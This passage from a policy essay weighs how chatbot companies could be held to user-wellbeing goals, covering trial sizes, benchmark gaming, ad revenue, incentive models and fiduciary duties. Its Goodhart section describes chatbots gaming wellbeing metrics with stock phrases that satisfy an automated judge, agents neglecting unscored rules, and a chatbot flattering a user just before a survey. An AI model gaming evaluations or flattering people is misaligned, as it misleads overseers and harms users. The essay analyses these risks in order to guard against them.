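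Dropout raises the required sample size again. If only 37% of people answer the final survey, as in Zhang's study, the company has to recruit about 477 per group to end up with 177. That restores the trial's power but doesn't remove the bias that arises if the people who drop out differ from those who stay. If 30% of people also ignore the version they were assigned, a true effect of 0.20 shrinks to an average of 0.14 across the group, and the original 392 per group rises to 800.

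The right trial also depends on how ambitious the company's goal is. A company that promises not to undermine its users' wellbeing has to show that any harm is smaller than some limit. A small trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show this. If the limit is 0.05 standard deviations and the chatbot is harmless, the company again needs about 6,270 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger harm, without adjusting for earlier scores.

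Support that users ask for can be easier to test because users define success themselves. Suppose a group of users each want to have two friends they could call by summer. If 30% succeed with the ordinary chatbot and 40% succeed with a version that helps them plan, a trial would need only about 353 people per group to detect the difference.

A trial of this size is too small to detect rare, severe harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000, the company would have to follow about 30,000 people, and one case wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused it. For harms like these, a company has to investigate individual incidents.

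### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually summarize Goodhart's law as the idea that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The learner who can't choose a course shows how this could happen. At first, the chatbots that invite the learner to weigh the options may be the ones that generally leave decisions to users. If a company then trains its chatbot on that metric, the chatbot may learn to ask "What matters most to you?" and recommend the programming course in the next sentence. The judge would pass this response because it contains the invitation, so the score would rise even though the learner has no more say than before.

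Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use failures on such metrics in training. This might well improve chatbots, but it would make scores on those metrics weaker evidence that users benefit. ImpactBench publishes its metrics and transcripts, which lets outsiders challenge a verdict but also lets developers train on the material. Lichkovski and colleagues published only part of their legal test and kept the rest private. A wellbeing test could likewise publish examples that show what each metric means and use new, private scenarios for the real test.

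Legal tests can be gamed too. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) warns that agents learn to complete tasks while neglecting rules that nobody scores, so its benchmark examines the full record of an agent's actions, not just the result. Kolt and colleagues recommend that experts review some cases by hand, partly because developers have an incentive to game automated tests.

Surveys of users are harder to game, but a company could still do it by sending the survey right after a pleasant conversation or counting only people who still use the product. A chatbot trained on survey scores might praise the man's progress the evening before a survey. The company would do better to keep at least one outcome, such as time spent with other people, out of training and run an occasional long trial to check whether users of versions with better behavior scores are still better off.

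| | Legal compliance | Chatbot's behavior | Users' wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | High for settled rules, low for vague ones such as a ban on flattery | High for a specific act, low for ideas such as respecting autonomy | Low, because questionnaires reflect different views of a good life |
| Cost | Low per run, plus lawyers to write and update the cases | Low per run (Madad estimates $12 to $15 to put ten models through 17 scenarios), plus expert review | High, with hundreds or thousands of people in each group |
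| Delay | Short, so a company can test before release | Short, so a company can test before release | Months or years |
| Agreement | Moderate among legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* (alpha of 0.651) | Lower on four ImpactBench metrics (alpha of 0.121 to 0.538) | People report on their own lives, but different questionnaires can point in different directions |
| Ease of gaming | Fairly easy, through loopholes or training on published cases | Easy, through stock phrases that satisfy the judge | Harder, but possible through the timing of surveys, selective dropout or lowering people's hopes |

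Legal tests look clearest partly because researchers have mostly tested compliance with clear laws. Some legal questions, such as whether a chatbot flattered a child in New York, are about as hard to judge as whether it followed a wellbeing clause. Wellbeing tests can also be simple. Checking whether a chatbot asked another question after a user said good night is as easy as checking whether an agent chose a copyrighted photograph.

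## Holding a company to a goal the law does not set

Suppose a company runs a year-long trial and finds that people who used its frank chatbot ended up slightly less lonely than people who used its flattering one. No law requires the company to release the frank version. If it does, it may lose customers, since 54.6% of the people in Ibrahim's comparison wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, and a rival can still offer them one. The loss would show up in the next quarter's accounts, while each user would benefit only a little and probably never notice.

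Customers can switch AI assistants quickly. In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) cites estimates from the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. The figures don't show why people switched, but they would make any company nervous about a change that made its product less pleasant.

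OpenAI had already felt this pressure in October 2025, when Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that reported Turley telling staff the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The investigation also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the flattering model of spring 2025, but others at OpenAI overruled the team.

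Companies don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, although the model's remaining fans protested again. But OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, or roughly 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). A company loses much less by disappointing a small, devoted group than by disappointing most of its users.

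### How the main assistants earn money

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to American adults on its free and cheapest paid tiers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. By late August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. Even $3 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion OpenAI expects to take in this year. The rest comes mainly from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay by usage.

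Anthropic shows no ads and earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. Google reserves its strongest Gemini models for paying users, and its latest results don't mention ads in the Gemini app. But Rijo quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai describing Google's approach to AI in its search engine as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out.

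OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they don't want to maximize engagement. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and says that ads never influence answers. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximize how long people stay and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be short. It adds that these incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

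A company's reason to care about the lonely man's two hours a night depends on how it earns money. If it sells ads, every extra reply is another place to show one, although OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as mental health. If it charges a flat subscription, his extra hours use computing power and bring in nothing, so it profits most from customers who pay every month and rarely visit. But he is unlikely to cancel if he has grown attached to the chatbot, so the company still profits from the attachment. A company that sells mostly to businesses has the least reason either to keep him chatting at night or to spend money finding out how he is doing.

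### Two tasks and one bonus

Companies also neglect wellbeing because it is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer (the principal) can measure only some of the tasks it pays a worker (the agent) to do. In its best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill students for the test and spend less time encouraging their curiosity, which the test doesn't measure.

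Suppose a chatbot company has a team that does *a* units of work on legal compliance and *b* units on users' wellbeing. The company can measure the compliance work, so it pays a bonus of α for each unit. It can't measure the wellbeing work, so it pays no bonus for that. The team also cares somewhat about both tasks for their own sake, and *m* is the value it places on a unit of either. Its payoff is

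(*m* + α)*a* + *mb* − (*a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *kab*).

The part in the second pair of brackets is the cost of the effort. If *k* is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, for example because the same engineers do both. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other easier. The team does best when one more unit of either task is worth exactly what it costs, which means that *m* + α = *a* + *kb* and *m* = *b* + *ka*. Solving these gives

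*a* = (*m* + α − *km*)/(1 − *k*²)

*b* = (*m* − *k*(*m* + α))/(1 − *k*²).

The table shows the results for three values of *k*. To make them comparable, *m* is 6, 4 and 2 respectively, so that the team always starts with 4 units of each task.

| Bonus (α) | Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | Tasks don't interact (*k* = 0) | Tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 compliance, 4 wellbeing | 4 compliance, 4 wellbeing | 4 compliance, 4 wellbeing |
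| 3 | 8 compliance, 2 wellbeing | 7 compliance, 4 wellbeing | 8 compliance, 6 wellbeing |
| 6 | 12 compliance, 0 wellbeing | 10 compliance, 4 wellbeing | 12 compliance, 8 wellbeing |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of 6 triples the compliance work and ends the wellbeing work, even though the team still cares about users.

That might still be a good trade. Suppose a unit of compliance work is worth *p* to society, a unit of wellbeing work is worth *q*, and the company measures compliance perfectly. The best bonus, counting the team's own costs and satisfaction, is then *p* − *kq*. If *k* is 0.5, the best bonus falls to zero once wellbeing work is worth twice as much per unit as compliance work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why employers sometimes pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work very well.

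Lawmakers still have reason to be strict with chatbot companies. Crisis protocols protect people's lives, so *p* is large for them. A weak bonus also won't make a team care about users if it doesn't already. If the team places no value on wellbeing work and the tasks compete, *b* is zero at every level of the bonus.

The conflict disappears when the same work serves both goals. A developer that trains flattery out of its model for everyone obeys New York's law on minors and also improves the product for the lonely man. But a company that checks ages could switch flattery off for minors and leave it on for him, and the law would do nothing for adults. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose dividing jobs so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. A chatbot company could assign wellbeing work to a separate team with its own budget. That would protect the team's time, but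 the team would still need permission to delay a release.

The pursuit of daily users may compete with wellbeing more than compliance does. A company knows its number of daily users every morning, and the "Code Orange" memo set a target for it. The same arithmetic applies when daily users are the measured task, but there is less reason to think the bonus rewards something valuable.

### What outsiders can enforce

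A published commitment gives a company's staff something to cite in meetings and journalists something to check, but the company can rewrite it. Anthropic says that Claude "will remain ad-free" and that the company will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit this approach. This is honest, but if Anthropic did introduce ads, it would have promised users only an explanation.

Some companies appoint outside experts. OpenAI announced an eight-member council on wellbeing and AI in October 2025, and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Such a council can warn a company about problems its engineers wouldn't think of. But it has little power unless it can delay a release or publish its disagreements, and its members can be replaced if the company chooses them.

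Independent tests depend less on the company's goodwill. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues let clinicians, teachers and other outsiders propose behaviors to test, and want to present the results in something like a nutrition label. A parent could then compare chatbots without reading a technical paper. But a label doesn't change how a chatbot behaves, and people who enjoy flattery may ignore the score. Outsiders also can't easily test a finished product with months of memory unless the company helps them. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulation could give researchers the technical access they need to test whether AI systems follow the law, and the same access would help with tests of wellbeing.

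Disclosing outcome data, such as the full results of every long trial, would come closest to showing whether users are better off. When disclosure is voluntary, companies tend to publish the good news. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but gave no figures. Even with figures, trust would not show that users were better off, because people can trust a product that is bad for them. A duty to disclose could also backfire. Measuring harm creates evidence for people suing the company, so some companies would choose not to measure it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring the trials too.

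| Means | What it can enforce | What it can't enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published commitment | Nothing by itself, though critics and courts can quote it | That the company keeps the commitment next year |
| Expert council | Only what the company has given it power to block | Advice that would cost a lot of revenue |
| Independent test | Public comparison with rivals on specific behavior | The release of a better version |
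| Disclosure of outcome data | Honest reporting, if a law or an outside auditor backs it | Any improvement in the outcomes |
| Consumer protection law | The truth of specific factual promises | A promise the company never made |

### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer protection law can make some voluntary promises enforceable. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was injured. State laws are broadly similar, and several states are using theirs against OpenAI.

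This helps with the lonely man, who couldn't prove an injury. If a company said it didn't optimize for time spent and then picked the version of its chatbot that kept people talking longest, a regulator could demand the records of that experiment and compare them with what the company had said, without needing a theory of wellbeing.

OpenAI's promise is about time, whereas the goal in the "Code Orange" memo was about daily users. A company could try to bring the man back every night and still truthfully say that it doesn't optimize for how long he stays. The January principles included the sentence about time under the heading "Long-term value". OpenAI's February announcement omits it under that heading, but refers readers back to the principles.

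Vague promises are harder to enforce. Courts usually treat a slogan such as "we care about your wellbeing" as puffery, which is sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. OpenAI also describes its Model Spec as a target, so one conversation that falls short of it doesn't make the document false. Lawyers who notice this will advise companies to promise less, because a company that says nothing about wellbeing is the safest from this kind of lawsuit. Enforcement therefore works best when users, business customers or regulators expect companies to make specific promises.

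### Balkin's information fiduciaries

A fiduciary duty would bind a company whether or not it had promised anything. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) lists four features that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel finds in fiduciary relationships. The fiduciary offers a useful service that takes expertise, needs power or property from the client to perform it, could abuse what the client hands over, and is impractical for the client to monitor. A chatbot that advises people about their medication fits well. The lonely man's chatbot fits less well, because it isn't clear what expertise he is relying on. But he has told it his secrets and can't find out what the company trained it to do.

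Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which means acting competently, and a duty of loyalty, which means not using the client for their own gain. A client who sues over a breach of the duty of care normally has to show an injury. Boine quotes an example about loyalty from the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. Target worked out which customers were pregnant and sent them coupons, which the customers found disturbing. It then hid the baby coupons among irrelevant ones, such as coupons for wine glasses, so that customers would use them without realizing Target had identified them as pregnant. Hartzog and Richards say this was legal and did not involve a duty of care, but would clearly violate a duty of loyalty.

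Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case for extending such duties to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Doctors and lawyers learn things that could harm their patients and clients, so the law forbids them to use that information against the people they serve. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position because they know a great deal about their users, who know very little about the companies and have to trust them. He proposed that these companies should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty.

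Balkin wanted technology companies to have narrower duties than doctors, because people expect less from a website. A company could still sell ads and make money from data, as long as it didn't betray or manipulate the people who trusted it. He also had a constitutional reason for the comparison. Despite the First Amendment, American law already limits what professionals may do with their clients' information, so a similar limit on technology companies might survive a challenge that would defeat an ordinary restriction on speech.

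### Khan and Pozen's objection

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that such a company would have divided loyalties. Most large American technology companies were incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe a fiduciary duty to the corporation and its shareholders. If the directors also owed loyalty to users, they would have to betray one group whenever the two groups' interests conflicted.

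Doctors have conflicts of interest too, since many earn more when they treat more. Khan and Pozen thought Facebook's conflict was far worse, because almost all of its revenue came from ads, which gave it a reason to get people to spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves. They argued that a duty to users would be weak if it left this business model alone, because taking users' interests seriously would mean ending it. They also found the proposed duties vague and their enforcement unclear, and they worried that lawmakers would adopt the idea instead of stronger measures, such as restricting the business model or breaking up dominant companies.

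Balkin answered that directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits. A factory's directors can't illegally pollute a river even if shareholders would gain from it, and a duty to users would limit directors in the same way. He is right about the law, but the practical worry remains. "Be loyal to your users" is less clear than a rule against dumping a particular chemical, so managers could choose whichever reading costs the company least.

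The objection is weaker for today's chatbot companies than it was for Facebook. OpenAI still gets most of its revenue from people and businesses that pay for the product, and Anthropic gets all of its revenue that way, so loyalty to users wouldn't destroy either business. That could change if advertising keeps growing as fast as it did this autumn. A duty of loyalty would be easier for a legislature to impose before companies depend on ads.

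### The 2026 proposal for chatbots

Erickson bases the duty on how companies design chatbots, whereas Balkin based it on the information companies hold. Erickson argues that if a company makes its product sound like an attentive adviser, it takes on an adviser's obligations. The objection that a tool can't have duties doesn't apply, because these obligations would fall on the company.

Under this proposal, the chatbot would have to disclose a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person would consider it compromised. If payday lenders had funded the company, for example, the chatbot would have to mention this to someone who asked about a small-business loan. If the conflict was serious enough, the chatbot could decline to answer and explain why. The company couldn't pass on what users told it without their permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation.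 It could still try to keep users engaged, but only when this didn't conflict with their interests.

The rule about lenders is clear and useful, but disclosure is less likely to help the lonely man. A notice that the company profits when he stays would be accurate, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, praise swayed people just as much when they knew it came from software.

Erickson expects companies to call the duty unworkable, and replies that law firms and medical offices could have said the same about their own duties, yet they meet them. That reply is only partly right, because a lawyer has a defined task, a licensing body and a long record of decided cases, while a chatbot may get questions about a tax form, a rash and a divorce in one evening. Erickson also acknowledges that people in India, Germany and Nigeria may understand a user's "best interest" differently, and leaves open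 how to reconcile those views with universal rights.

### What a court would have to decide

Suppose a legislature adopted the duty and the lonely man sued. His lawyer could make two quite different claims.

The first is that the company put its own profit ahead of him. The lawyer would ask for the company's experiments and might find that it had tried several replies to "good night" and kept the one that led to the longest sessions. A judge could call this disloyal without deciding what a good life is. As Boine explains, fiduciaries generally may not keep profits from a conflict of interest. A court could therefore take those profits from the company even if the man could not prove that it had made him lonelier, which would partly remove the problem of proving causation.

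The second claim is that the company failed to act in his best interest because its chatbot never suggested that he see other people. The judge would face all the questions that make a wellbeing clause hard to write, and each side's experts would contradict the other's because no profession sets standards for a chatbot that keeps someone company in the evening. If judges deferred to the company, the duty would add little, but if they judged with hindsight, companies would protect themselves by having their chatbots recommend a therapist to everybody, including the man whose wife has just died.

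Consent could weaken even the first claim. The usual definition of loyalty, which Erickson quotes, forbids a fiduciary from profiting at the client's expense "without the beneficiary's consent". A company could get that consent through a clause deep in its terms of service. To prevent that, the legislature would have to say that users can't sign away certain protections, such as the one against manipulation.

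So a fiduciary duty would close much of the gap between the law and the goal of not undermining users. It would also help people who ask for support. If the man tells the chatbot to end their conversations at eleven, and the company trains it to find reasons to continue, a court could recognize the betrayal easily enough. For advice that nobody asked for, the duty would mostly move the dispute from the company to the courts. That would be some improvement, because precedents would gradually clarify the duty, but it could take many years and lawsuits before companies knew what it required. A legislature could avoid most of that by enacting only the duty of loyalty, with a short list of forbidden conduct, and leaving unrequested advice to companies and their users.
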